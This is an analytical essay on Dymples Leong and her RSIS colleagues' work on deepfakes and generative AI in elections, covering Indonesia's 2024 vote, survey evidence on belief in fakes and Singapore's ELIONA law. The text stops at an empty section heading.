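# Dymples Leong on Generative AI and Deepfakes in Southeast Asian Elections

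## What Leong has written about deepfakes and elections

Dymples Leong is an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) in Singapore. CENS is part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. She studies disinformation, influence campaigns, social media and strategic communications, according to her RSIS staff profile, *Ms Dymples Leong*. She has published little on deepfakes, and much of what RSIS has published on AI in elections comes from her colleagues or from speakers at its conferences.

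Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that AI has made or altered to realistically show someone saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately rather than by mistake. An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to change what a public believes or does. These categories only partly overlap. For example, a party can use generative AI without deceiving anyone by publishing an obvious AI cartoon of its own candidate, and an influence operation can use true stories and no AI.

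### From foreign interference to deepfakes

Leong's earliest RSIS commentaries, from 2015 and 2016, are about the Islamic State group's use of Telegram, its appeal to Muslim women in the West, and the security risks of live video streaming. An earlier biography, International Policy Digest's *Dymples Leong*, describes her as a Senior Analyst at the centre with an interest in behavioural insights and online radicalisation. Her degree is in marketing and management, and much of her writing is about methods of persuasion. She wrote about targeted advertising in 2018, and about data brokers and the K-pop fans who take over political hashtags in 2020.

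The first work on elections listed under Leong's name is *Securing Elections and Beyond*, a March 2020 report on the lessons of Canada's 2019 federal election. RSIS published it within a month of two other works under her name, one on cases of foreign interference in Asia and one on countermeasures. Together, they reflect the debate at the time, which was about foreign states meddling in votes. The report's title refers to election security in general and doesn't mention AI, and Canada had voted three years before ChatGPT appeared.

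Leong's longest work on deepfakes is "Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Asia" (2022), a chapter on pages 23 to 49 of *Deep Fakes: Algorithms and Society*, a short Routledge volume edited by Michael Filimowicz. (RSIS's list swaps the chapter and book titles.) Leong (2023) then wrote *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia* for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. According to RSIS's 2023 notice of the article, she argues that deepfakes are becoming a commercial product and that this will cause new problems for the information space of the Asia-Pacific.

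A convincing deepfake once required source footage, computing power and somebody who knew how to train a model. When a company sells deepfakes as a service, a buyer needs only a sample of the target's face or voice and some money. Commercialisation is therefore a reason to expect more deepfakes from more people, but it is not evidence that viewers will believe them or vote differently.

Leong's colleagues at RSIS wrote on related questions, and their work is easily confused with hers. According to an RSIS list of staff articles, Asha Hemrajani published a piece three days before Leong's article, asking whether the rest of Asia should copy China's law on deepfakes. Sagun Trajano and Jalli (2024), in *AI and Elections*, drew lessons for Southeast Asia two days after Indonesia voted. Ang and Faizal (2024), in *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence*, warned that deepfakes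 combined with cyberattacks threaten more than elections and the victims of scams. Benjamin Ang heads the centre where Leong works, and RSIS's *Centre Staff* lists them both, but Leong did not write either of the 2024 commentaries.

### The Taylor Swift article

The centre's fullest argument about AI and elections in 2024 is harder to attribute. It appears in an article about Taylor Swift and the dangers that AI-made images pose to elections, published in The Interpreter, the online magazine of Australia's Lowy Institute, on 18 September 2024, according to RSIS's *Op-Eds*. RSIS's *Centre Staff Publications* includes the article among the output of CENS staff but names no author. The same list includes an article on Chinese retail platforms that RSIS elsewhere credits to Xue Zhang, so inclusion shows only that an article came from the centre, not who wrote it. The Taylor Swift article is therefore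 evidence of how someone at the centre saw the problem, but not of Leong's own views.

The occasion was a month-long episode traced in detail by *Fake it off* (2024), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation. Satirical accounts had circulated AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supporting Donald Trump. On 18 August 2024, Trump posted some of them himself, as if she had endorsed him. On 10 September, Swift endorsed his opponent, Kamala Harris, and in the same post expressed concern about the danger of such fakes. New AI images followed immediately, some showing her as a communist. If the August images affected the race, they may well have hurt Trump, since they gave Swift a public reason to speak.

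The Lowy article goes on to argue that public awareness of deepfakes has grown, but so has the willingness of campaigns to use them. As fakes multiply, people become sceptical of everything they see online and begin to dismiss genuine images, audio and video. Governments have started to respond. The article cites American states that ban deepfakes in state elections, South Korea's ban on AI-generated deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and the Singapore bill that later became ELIONA, which bans realistic manipulated depictions of candidates. *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Soon and Quek, 2024) also covers the South Korean ban. The Lowy article adds that the public should check the source, intention and context of what it sees.

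The article acknowledges that the potential influence of deepfakes on opinion in election periods "has yet to be fully understood". It attributes this to the speed of progress and gives OpenAI's "Strawberry" as the example, which is an odd choice because Strawberry was the code name of a reasoning model that produced text, not images or voices. A more basic reason for the uncertainty is that the article moves between several different effects, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

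### Deceived, deterred, doubtful or used to it

The most obvious fear is that voters will believe a fake and change their vote. The article's example is Slovakia, where a recording appeared to catch Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. The article wrongly dates the Slovak recordings to February 2024. Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, and the audio spread two days earlier, during the legal pause in campaigning. The correct date makes the case more worrying, because the pause left little time for a public rebuttal. Progressive Slovakia then finished second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's party, Smer. Only the sequence of events supports the claim, often made by commentators, that a deepfake decided the election, and parties lose ground late in campaigns for many reasons.

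Deepfakes can also be used to discourage people from voting, rather than to change their opinions. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters received phone calls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. The calls reached thousands of voters and cost US$150 to make, according to Magzter's *Go Beyond Laws to Keep AI From Tainting Elections*. They illustrate Leong's point about commercialisation well, but they are a weaker example of electoral harm, because Biden won easily even though his name was not on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in. The calls may still have kept some people at home without changing the result, since the contest was never close. Of the Lowy article's three foreign cases, researchers could best measure the effect of this one, because turnout is recorded and they could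 compare people who received the calls with similar people who did not.

Because people know that deepfakes exist, a person can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording, and the excuse sounds more plausible the more fakes the public has seen. In the article's example, misinformation about an alleged deepfake in Gabon "resulted in an attempted coup". President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke in late 2018, and his stiff manner in a New Year video led opponents to suggest that it was a deepfake. A week later, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station, but the coup failed within hours.

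Gabon is a poor example of the claim. Nobody has shown that the video was fake, so the case does show people doubting footage that was probably real. But the soldiers complained in their broadcast that the speech had deepened doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern, which makes sense only if the man on the screen was Bongo. The rumour may have added to the tension, but "resulted in" is a much stronger claim. No election was under way, and the president's opponents stood to gain from the doubt, whereas the liar's dividend usually protects the powerful person whom the evidence would embarrass.

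The last effect, which needs no victim, is that synthetic material may become an ordinary part of campaigning. In Indonesia's 2024 race, for example, a video recreated the dead president Suharto. The Swift images belong here as much as under deception, since they began as jokes but were no longer presented as jokes by the time they reached Trump's account. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports the idea that most of the activity is of this kind. Deceptive use in the 2024 elections was limited, despite predictions of a "deepfake deluge", and much of the rest was open or promotional. The paper urges security researchers to separate deepfakes from these uses when they model threats. Some of these uses are plainly helpful, such as translating election information into the languages of minority voters. It is harder to tell whether a flattering AI portrait of a candidate does harm, and counting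 deceived voters will not settle that.

### What it takes to show an electoral effect

To show that a deepfake changed an election result, a researcher has to establish that voters saw or heard it, that some of them believed it, that some of the believers changed their vote or their decision to vote because of it and not because of other events that week, and that there were enough of them to change the result. If *N* voters saw or heard the deepfake, a share *b* believed it, and a share *c* of the believers changed their behaviour as a result, the number of changed votes is *N* × *b* × *c*. A voter who switches from one leading party to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, and a supporter of either party who stays at home changes it by one.

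Slovakia's election shows how many votes a deepfake may have to shift to change a result. The gap between the top two parties was roughly 150,000 votes out of nearly three million. Suppose, for illustration, that 500,000 voters heard the recording, that half believed it, and that one believer in twenty switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Those 12,500 switchers would have moved the gap by 25,000 votes, a sixth of what was needed. With the same reach and belief, 30% of the believers would have had to switch to account for the whole gap. Even these assumptions favour a large effect, because the people readiest to believe that a liberal politician rigs elections were mostly not going to vote for him anyway. In a race decided by a few thousand votes, the same recording could have changed the result.

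View counts measure only how often a deepfake was seen. Experiments can measure some of its effect on viewers, by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of a group that did not see it. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, published by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reviews a recent surge of such studies and finds that much of the popular fear rests on speculation. However, experiments show fakes to people who might never have encountered them otherwise. They also usually ask for opinions soon afterwards, while a real vote may be weeks away, giving rivals time to respond.

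The dispute was still going on when the Lowy article appeared. TIME reported in September 2024 that many researchers thought the danger was overblown and voters were more discerning than people feared. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen replied that their studies had used outdated tools, and pointed to a database of hundreds of political deepfakes, many of which had done real harm. His point about the tools is a good one, and it gets stronger as they improve, because a finding that people saw through the fakes of 2021 is weak evidence that they will see through those of 2026. But the database does not show that deepfakes have decided elections, since a deepfake can humiliate a candidate or frighten her out of public life without changing a single vote. That harm is still reason enough to object to it.

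### The conference reports

Leong and Gulizar Haciyakupoglu also co-edited two reports on the centre's annual DRUMS (distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears) conference. The first is Tan, Prada and colleagues (2025), *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024*, for which Leong was also one of eleven rapporteurs. The second is RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026). Both summarise other people's talks, and the views in them are the speakers' own.

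The speakers' views were generally less alarmed than those in the Lowy article. Graham Brookie of DFRLab told the November 2024 meeting that AI in that year's elections had been "pervasive, but not persuasive", and that no case had definitively shown generative AI swinging a result. He partly credited resilient institutions. The lack of a proven case is limited reassurance, because influence on a result is hard to prove and a modest effect in a close race could easily escape notice. Brookie still thought generative AI was speeding up a loss of trust that was already under way.

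In October 2025, Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, said that people tend not to fall for a deepfake of someone they know well, but are more likely to be taken in amid the confusion of a calamity or when they encounter the fake in private, with nobody to check it against. He also considered fake audio more effective than fake video, partly because it takes less data and computing power to make. By his account, the New Hampshire calls should have been more convincing because they were audio and reached people alone on the phone, but less convincing because they imitated one of the most familiar voices in the country. Watts added that AI was still difficult to use convincingly, which may no longer be true.

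Pieter Pandie, of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Indonesia, told the 2024 conference that disinformation in the region was becoming harder for audiences to verify as it moved from text to video and audio, and that deepfakes of prominent politicians had added to the difficulty. In a national survey in Indonesia, 96.7% of respondents had never attended a digital literacy programme, though people can learn to distrust a video without taking a course.

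Even exposure, the simplest link, is hard to measure. Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore reported in 2025 that one in three respondents had regularly come across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to Singapore's general election that year. She gave three possible reasons the figure was not higher: political actors held back, the law deterred them, or some content was so realistic that voters did not recognise it. The third would make the figure unreliable, because respondents could report only the fakes they noticed, along with any real footage they mistook for fake. Soon also worried about content that deceives nobody, and suggested that AI that makes a candidate look soft and friendly could draw voters away from policy and bread-and-butter questions.

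Sahana Udupa, an anthropologist at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, doubted at the same meeting that deepfakes had much effect on elections. She thought that how material spreads matters more than how sophisticated the technology is. Many AI fakes are easy to debunk, she said, and those that take hold draw on a story that people already find powerful. She described party workers who settle into trusted WhatsApp groups and post as members of the community. When a message comes from a senior relative, others in the group may feel obliged to agree with it and pass it on, whether or not it was made with AI.

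## Indonesia's 2024 election

Dymples Leong has no confirmed published statement on Indonesia's 2024 election, including on the Suharto video. The closest is a commentary about a deepfake of Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, written for the Singapore broadcaster CNA on 17 January 2024, four weeks before Indonesians voted. *RTBS Hot Topic*, a reading list from Singapore's National Library Board, credits it to her. The detailed evidence on Indonesia comes from others, mainly researchers at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre, and some of Leong's RSIS colleagues.

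Indonesia chose a president and a legislature on 14 February 2024. Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general, defeated Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java. Prabowo's running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, a son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo.

### Four items from the campaign

Suharto ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008. On 7 January 2024, Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Suharto's old party, Golkar, posted a three-minute video in which a lifelike copy of the dead president asked voters to elect Golkar's candidates. The party made the video itself, according to an Indonesian news report cited in BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Erwin said he wanted to remind people how important their votes were. Baharudin (2024), in *Spread of deepfakes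 in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation*, reported 4.2 million views on X within five days. The count had reached 4.7 million by 12 February, when CNN's *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* reported that the video was also on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube.

Prabowo's own campaign produced the most visible AI material of the election. Its theme was *gemoy*, slang for cute or cuddly, and it presented Prabowo, a general associated with human rights abuses, as a chubby-cheeked, dancing cartoon grandfather. Tapsell's *The great rebrand* attributes the work to a professional team that included local and foreign companies. The cartoons appeared on billboards and in television advertisements, and an app let supporters generate pictures of themselves with the candidates in return for personal information. In surveys taken a month before the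 vote, 60% of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign, and over 70% of those liked it, or at least 42% of the public.

Nobody has publicly identified the makers of the other two items. One altered a speech that Prabowo had given in Indonesian at the defence ministry so that he appeared to deliver it in Arabic, presumably to raise his standing with Muslim voters. The other was a video with audio in which Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, seemed to scold Anies, the candidate his party was backing. It was probably meant to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet. About a fifth of voters had come across each item, according to the ISEAS survey.

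### Open promotion and deception

*Generative Propaganda* offers a way to sort these items, though its evidence comes from Taiwan and India. The researchers recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to people who track and counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants and influencers. They found participants through experts and then through referrals from other participants, so the study describes the kinds of use these people saw but cannot be used to estimate what share of all AI content was deceptive.

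The study classifies AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the depiction flatters or attacks. It calls flattering depictions that are obviously AI "soft fakes" and mocking ones "deep roasts". An "auth fake" is a flattering depiction in which the use of AI is hidden but the candidate has authorised it, such as a speech dubbed into another language. The study uses "deepfake" only for attacks in which the use of AI is hidden, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

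By that scheme, the gemoy cartoons are soft fakes and only the Paloh recording is a deepfake. The Arabic speech resembles the dubbed speeches that Indian campaigns commissioned, but there is no evidence that Prabowo authorised it. The Suharto video is harder to classify, because whether a fake is obvious depends on what the viewer already knows. Its sponsor was known and most Indonesians know Suharto is dead, so it was probably not meant to fool anyone. Yet Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 14.5% of respondents in the ISEAS survey thought the speech was authentic. Some may have taken it for old footage, a reasonable mistake, since Suharto spent decades campaigning for Golkar.

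Indian creators had practical reasons not to deceive viewers. A deceptive video could bring a defamation charge or lose an influencer future work, and a cartoon conveyed its message just as well. One consultant in *Generative Propaganda* said he had made a candidate's image more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was not real. Indonesian campaigns may have had a similar incentive, since, according to BenarNews, the election commission's guidelines for online campaigning prohibited defamation and false information.

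A campaign can be open about using AI and still not inform voters. Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at the Indonesian news group Tempo, told Rappler that the cartoons were a new form of information manipulation. Tapsell argues that the cartoons, though not meant as explicit lies, covered up Prabowo's past while he avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might have asked about it. Fact-checkers had prepared for deepfakes but had little to say about the cartoons, because they contained no claims to rate as true or false.

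It is also hard to say how many votes the cartoons won. In the same surveys, over 57% of weekly TikTok users and 61.6% of daily users said they were likely to vote for Prabowo, compared with 40% of daily X users. But TikTok's users are younger, and people who already liked Prabowo had more reason to watch his videos. Tapsell himself considers Widodo's support the most important factor. By one estimate, Prabowo spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals. The dances and paid influencers in his campaign also did not require AI.

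### What the ISEAS survey measured

*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) provides the best evidence on the two anonymous fakes. ISEAS and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces. The first round ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and the second from 2 to 9 February 2024, just before the vote. The two rounds had 1,919 respondents in common. In both, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each presidential ticket.

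In the second round, interviewers played both fakes to everyone. They asked whether the respondent had seen the video before, and whether the conversation or speech "really took place". Respondents could answer the second question by saying that it did happen, that they were doubtful, or that they did not know.

| Share of all respondents | Paloh scolding Anies | Prabowo speaking Arabic |
|---|---|---|
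| Had seen or heard it before | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| Thought it really happened | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| Doubtful | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| Did not know or gave no answer | 14.0% | 11.4% |

More people had come across the Paloh recording, but fewer believed it. The belief figures include everyone who first came across the fake during the interview, so they do not measure how many people were fooled by it during the campaign. People may also be less suspicious when they scroll past a clip on a phone than when an interviewer has just asked them whether it is real.

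In a Fulcrum article, Wihardja and Nuurrianti Jalli conclude that 60–75% of respondents could identify the deepfakes. This overstates the result, since "doubtful" is a weaker answer than "fake". The reported questions also included no genuine clip, so a respondent who distrusts every political video would score as well as one who can tell real from fake. The survey may also overstate how many people were deceived. About one respondent in seven said that an election speech by Suharto, who is dead, took place, so some of the 17.6% who accepted the Paloh recording may have been guessing or have misunderstood the question.

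### Selective exposure and selective belief

Selective exposure is the tendency of a candidate's supporters to seek out material that fits their views and avoid material that does not. Selective belief is their tendency to accept or reject a claim they see based on which candidate it helps. If both are strong, a fake attacking Anies will mostly reach and convince people who already oppose him.

Muhtadi and Wihardja tested for both with a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimated how the odds of having seen or believed a fake changed with each extra point on the 0-to-10 voting scale, after accounting for age, gender, income, education and religion. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. A hypothetical ratio of 0.9 per point would mean that the odds of believing the fake were about a third as high for a voter who rated Anies 10 as for one who rated him 0,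 because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35.

There was little evidence of selective exposure. Support for a candidate did not significantly predict whether someone had come across the Paloh recording. People more inclined to vote for Ganjar were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech, perhaps because the video was aimed at Muslim voters and his supporters lean towards pluralist politics.

There was somewhat more evidence for selective belief. People more inclined to vote for Anies were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him. Those inclined towards Anies or Ganjar also seemed less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but this result reached only the 85% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and weakened when the model included TikTok use. Prabowo's supporters were no more likely than others to believe the speech. The main analysis tested twelve relationships (three tickets,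 two fakes, and both exposure and belief), and two reached the 95% level. About one in twenty such tests would produce a false positive by chance, so the pattern is plausible but uncertain.

The paper's main advantage is that respondents gave their voting preferences in November and their reactions to the fakes in February, so the fakes should not have been able to shape the preferences. This reasoning holds for the Paloh recording, which went viral in January, but is weaker for the Arabic speech. According to the paper's own references, Indonesia's communications ministry labelled that video a hoax on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews began, so some respondents could have seen it before they stated a preference.

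The partisan patterns were stronger when the analysis used the February preferences instead. By this measure, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both fakes and to believe the Arabic speech. But respondents gave these preferences after more than two months of campaigning, in the same interview as their answers about the fakes, so a fake could have influenced their preference as easily as their preference influenced whether they believed it.

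Ordinary rumours divided voters more clearly than the AI fakes did. 48% of respondents had heard that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that let Gibran run, and 31% believed it. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe this, and Prabowo's were less likely. The authors suggest that the AI fakes divided people less because the technology was still crude, and that deepfakes could become as polarising as other disinformation. Another possible reason is that partisans had less at stake in whether Prabowo can speak Arabic than in whether a court had bent the rules for his running mate.

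None of this shows that a deepfake changed any votes. Voters' preferences probably shape what they believe more than the reverse, which is what the authors set out to show. That suggests a limit on the damage, because the voters Anies could have lost over the Paloh recording were the ones most inclined to reject it. A recording can still discourage a lukewarm supporter or harden an opponent's views. The same people answered survey questions about Anies before and after the recording spread, which could have allowed a more direct test. If support for him fell further among people who had come across the recording than among similar people who had not, that would suggest an effect but not prove one, because the two groups might have differed in other ways. The paper does not report this comparison.

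### How much could 4.7 million views matter?

The Suharto video's 4.7 million views on X equal 2.3% of Indonesia's roughly 204.8 million registered voters in 2024, if each view came from a different registered voter. In the election commission's final count, Prabowo, whom Golkar supported, received about 96.2 million votes, 55.2 million more than Anies, who came second with about 41.0 million. If every view represented a voter who switched from Anies to Prabowo because of the video, an unrealistic assumption, the switches would account for 9.4 million votes of that margin, or 17%. Prabowo also needed more than half of all valid votes to avoid a second round, and he exceeded that threshold by about 14.1 million votes, three times the number of views.

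But the video was an appeal to vote for Golkar's legislative candidates, and the legislative race was much closer. Golkar came second with about 23.2 million votes, roughly 2.2 million behind the Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDI-P). The video's view count is more than twice that gap, so it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Golkar also gained about six million votes compared with 2019, but the party had backed the winning presidential ticket, so that gain cannot be credited to the video.

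Views are a poor measure of voters in either contest. One person can watch a video several times, and the count can include foreigners, teenagers too young to vote and journalists writing about the controversy. Some Indonesians watched in disgust, and one critic quoted by BenarNews predicted that the video would make the party's candidates look worse. But the count omits everyone who saw the video on another platform, and more Indonesians used TikTok for political information than any other social network. That omission might be large. If the ISEAS survey's figure of 23.2% held for all registered voters, about 47.5 million people would have come across the Paloh recording, ten times the Suharto video's view count on X.

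The Suharto video could also have worked without deceiving anyone, because a voter who knew it was fake might still have felt nostalgic for Suharto's rule and voted for his party.

### Rules and the RSIS assessments

Indonesia's General Elections Commission issued no rules on AI in the campaign. The communications ministry circulated a letter on AI ethics in December 2023, but it was only advisory. The Association for Elections and Democracy, an Indonesian civil society group, proposed that campaigns label anything they made with AI. RSIS staff member Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Jalli, a professor at Oklahoma State University and visiting fellow at ISEAS, wrote for RSIS in February 2024 that the commission's hands-off stance was surprising and left voters to separate fact from fakery by themselves.

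Their criticism is fair, but a labelling rule would have been more effective against some of the four items than others. It would have bound Golkar and Prabowo's team, which had campaigned under their own names, but the anonymous makers of the Paloh recording would have had little reason to obey. *Generative Propaganda* found the same pattern in India, where fear of the law restrained people with a reputation and a business to protect much more than it restrained anonymous accounts.

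A year later, Trajano and Priamarizki (2025) argued in *Southeast Asia faces AI influence on elections* that worries about deepfakes had distracted people from more serious harms. Writing in The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, they acknowledged that some darker deepfakes had appeared but said campaigns had more often used AI to polish a candidate's image than to attack opponents. They thought Prabowo's cuddly image drew attention away from corruption and the economy. Their other main concern was microtargeting, the use of personal data to send tailored messages to particular groups, often through private channels where outsiders cannot check them.

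Their point about image-making fits the record well, but the evidence on microtargeting is weaker. Their example is the campaign's appeal to young voters, who they say made up about 60% of the electorate. A message aimed at that many voters is closer to mass advertising. The gemoy app collected personal data that a campaign could use for targeting, but this shows only that targeting was possible, not that it had an effect.

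In January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court barred candidates from using AI to excessively manipulate their campaign pictures of themselves. The same article describes this more broadly, as a prohibition on AI for political campaigning. Trajano and Priamarizki consider blanket bans an "easy cop-out" that may push AI use out of sight, and prefer disclosure. They note that when OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its tools, Prabowo's team turned to another image generator, Midjourney. The court's rule could restrain another campaign like gemoy, but it would not cover an anonymous recording of a party chairman scolding his candidate.

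## Singapore's 2025 general election

On 22 October 2024, six months before Singapore voted, the government ordered internet providers to block ten foreign-run websites that posed as Singaporean. The next day, Benjamin Ang and Leong explained the danger in RSIS's *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore* (2024), warning that foreign actors might use such sites during election campaigns. This warning is the closest Leong came to commenting on the 2025 election, on which she has no confirmed statement.

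### Websites in waiting

The sites mostly carried harmless lifestyle and entertainment news, which Ang and Leong considered dangerous because it makes a site look like a real outlet. The operator can then add a story that serves a foreign government and run it on dozens of sister sites, so that readers mistake repetition for corroboration. Fake social media accounts would probably spread the links. Their team had seen a cryptocurrency business use the same method commercially, boasting of more than a hundred news articles that were really one story copied across a hundred sites. That example shows how easily a network can fake wide coverage, but not whether anyone believed it. The team found no sign that anyone had used the sites in a campaign against Singapore.

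Ang and Leong supported the blocks and said other laws, such as the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, might need updating to cover such sites. They also wanted existing media literacy programmes to teach people that innocuous news can be a cover. They did not mention AI, although the Ministry of Home Affairs said the sites used AI-generated content, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore blocks 10 fake websites ahead of elections*.

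Ang and Leong returned to the subject a month after the election in RSIS's *Blocked but Not Gone* (2025). One blocked site, Alamak.io, had apparently come back as Asianews.io, created three days after the block. The two sites shared an internet address and a web-traffic tracking code. They thought the block had still achieved something, because the new site covered Southeast Asia in general and no longer targeted Singapore directly. The paper mentioned AI-generated news sites in passing and did not discuss the election.

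Later evidence partly supports their warning. In *Six inauthentic websites blocked for potential threat* (2026), MHA reported that four more foreign-run sites had carried election news during the 2025 campaign, and that most had been largely inactive until the election was called. But the ministry described news copied from real outlets, not false stories about candidates, and gave no readership figures. It blocked the sites almost a year after the vote.

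### What ELIONA bans

Copied news would not usually break the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA, which is about false depictions of candidates. Parliament passed it in October 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, set out four conditions in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024). The law bans content only if it meets all of them:

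- It is online election advertising, meaning material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a candidate or party.
- Someone generated or altered it digitally.
- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it.

The second condition covers ordinary editing as well as AI. The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) gives the example of a video that adds a long pause between two sentences a candidate really spoke. Publishing banned content carries a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. People who shared it have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false. Private messages and election news from authorised news agencies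 are exempt.

The ban runs from the writ that calls the election until polls close, which in 2025 meant 15 April to 3 May. Until nominations close, it protects only people who have paid their election deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. After that it protects every nominated candidate.

A candidate who wants a review sends an online request to the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, and declares that the depiction is false. Officials then check the material with detection tools. If they uphold the complaint, the Returning Officer can order the person who posted it, the platform or an internet provider to remove the material or block access to it in Singapore. A platform that refuses can be fined up to S$1 million. The technical check guards against the liar's dividend, since without it a candidate could get a genuine but embarrassing recording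 removed by calling it fake. Candidates who knowingly make a false declaration can lose their seats.

The ban also covers fakes that flatter a candidate. Teo argued that a fake that helps one candidate must hurt another. In her *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, she added that officials' judgments about which fakes were favourable would be highly subjective. Using AI to make a video of a candidate reading a speech is illegal even if the words are the candidate's own and the speech was written without AI. Singapore would therefore ban the authorised AI dubbing that Indian campaigns used.

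In Indonesia, such a law would probably have covered the video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. It would not have covered the cartoons of him, which were unrealistic, or the video of Suharto, who was not a candidate.

The rule disadvantages small parties, which could otherwise use AI dubbing to address voters in all four of Singapore's official languages. Gerald Giam, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, raised the question of resources in Parliament, according to The Online Citizen's *SDP vice-chairman raises concerns over election advertising law amid upcoming elections* (2024). Subtitles would presumably still be legal, but they are less engaging.

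### Speed, satire and free speech

The best argument for giving an official these powers is that a court case over a fake released in the week of the vote would end long after polling day. Singapore's 2025 campaign lasted nine days, followed by a "cooling-off" day without campaigning. In a survey reported in *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026), about a quarter of respondents said they chose whom to vote for on the cooling-off day or polling day.

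Teo expected platforms to obey an order within hours of the Returning Officer issuing it. In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (2024), He Ting Ru, another Workers' Party MP, supported the bill but asked how long the investigation before an order would take. Teo set no deadline and said the officer would have to balance speed against rigour. Fast removal also makes mistakes harder to undo. Someone whose genuine video is removed can appeal to the Returning Officer and then ask a court to review the decision, but in a nine-day campaign the answer may come too late.

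Teo told MPs that memes and satire would be safe if they did not mislead people about what a candidate had said or done. This easily protects obvious caricature, but deadpan satire is riskier because the legal test is whether some people would reasonably believe it. Labelling content as AI-generated is no defence because, Teo said, viewers miss labels and people can remove them before reposting. A commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2024) called the bill "surgical" but argued for more use of labels, partly because they teach the public what AI can do.

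Lasse Schuldt made a broader free-speech objection in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024). Earlier laws in the region generally punished falsehoods only if they were likely to cause harm. ELIONA requires no such proof, and Schuldt feared that governments would become "arbiters of truth". He was right that it can punish a harmless fake, but he overstated its reach when he wrote that it covers every election-related deepfake, since a fake celebrity endorsement would be legal. Six days after his post, Teo effectively replied when she told Parliament that nobody can know beforehand how far a fake will alter an election. That is a good reason to take a fake down quickly, because researchers can rarely establish its effect on votes even years later. It is a weaker reason to imprison somebody for it after the election, when a court has time to consider whether it was likely to do harm.

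Some critics distrusted the people who would enforce the law. Bryan Lim of the opposition Singapore Democratic Party pointed out that the Elections Department is under the Prime Minister's Office, and said enforcement would test the government's commitment to a level playing field. The activist Kirsten Han, who had received two orders under Singapore's existing law on online falsehoods, told Rest of World that more state power was not the answer to every problem. Teo replied that the same criteria apply to every party and that the government would tell the public about orders it issued.

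Others doubted that the law would reach the worst offenders. One noted that the fake Slovak recording had spread on Telegram and worried about the exemption for private messages, which covers family chats but not large groups that anyone can join. Ang told The Straits Times that the law was "only one part of the battle", along with help from platforms, public education and people's own restraint (Chin, 2024, *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*).

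A deepfake of former president Halimah Yacob showed another gap in the law. In April 2025, she said she would file a police report over the video, which made her appear to criticise the government, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Fake social media accounts target political parties ahead of GE2025* (2025). International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025* treats the video as a breach of the 2024 rules, but ELIONA did not protect Halimah because she was not a candidate. During the debate, MPs had asked about fakes of influential non-candidates, and Teo had replied that it would be hard to decide who was influential enough to be covered.

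### The 73 videos

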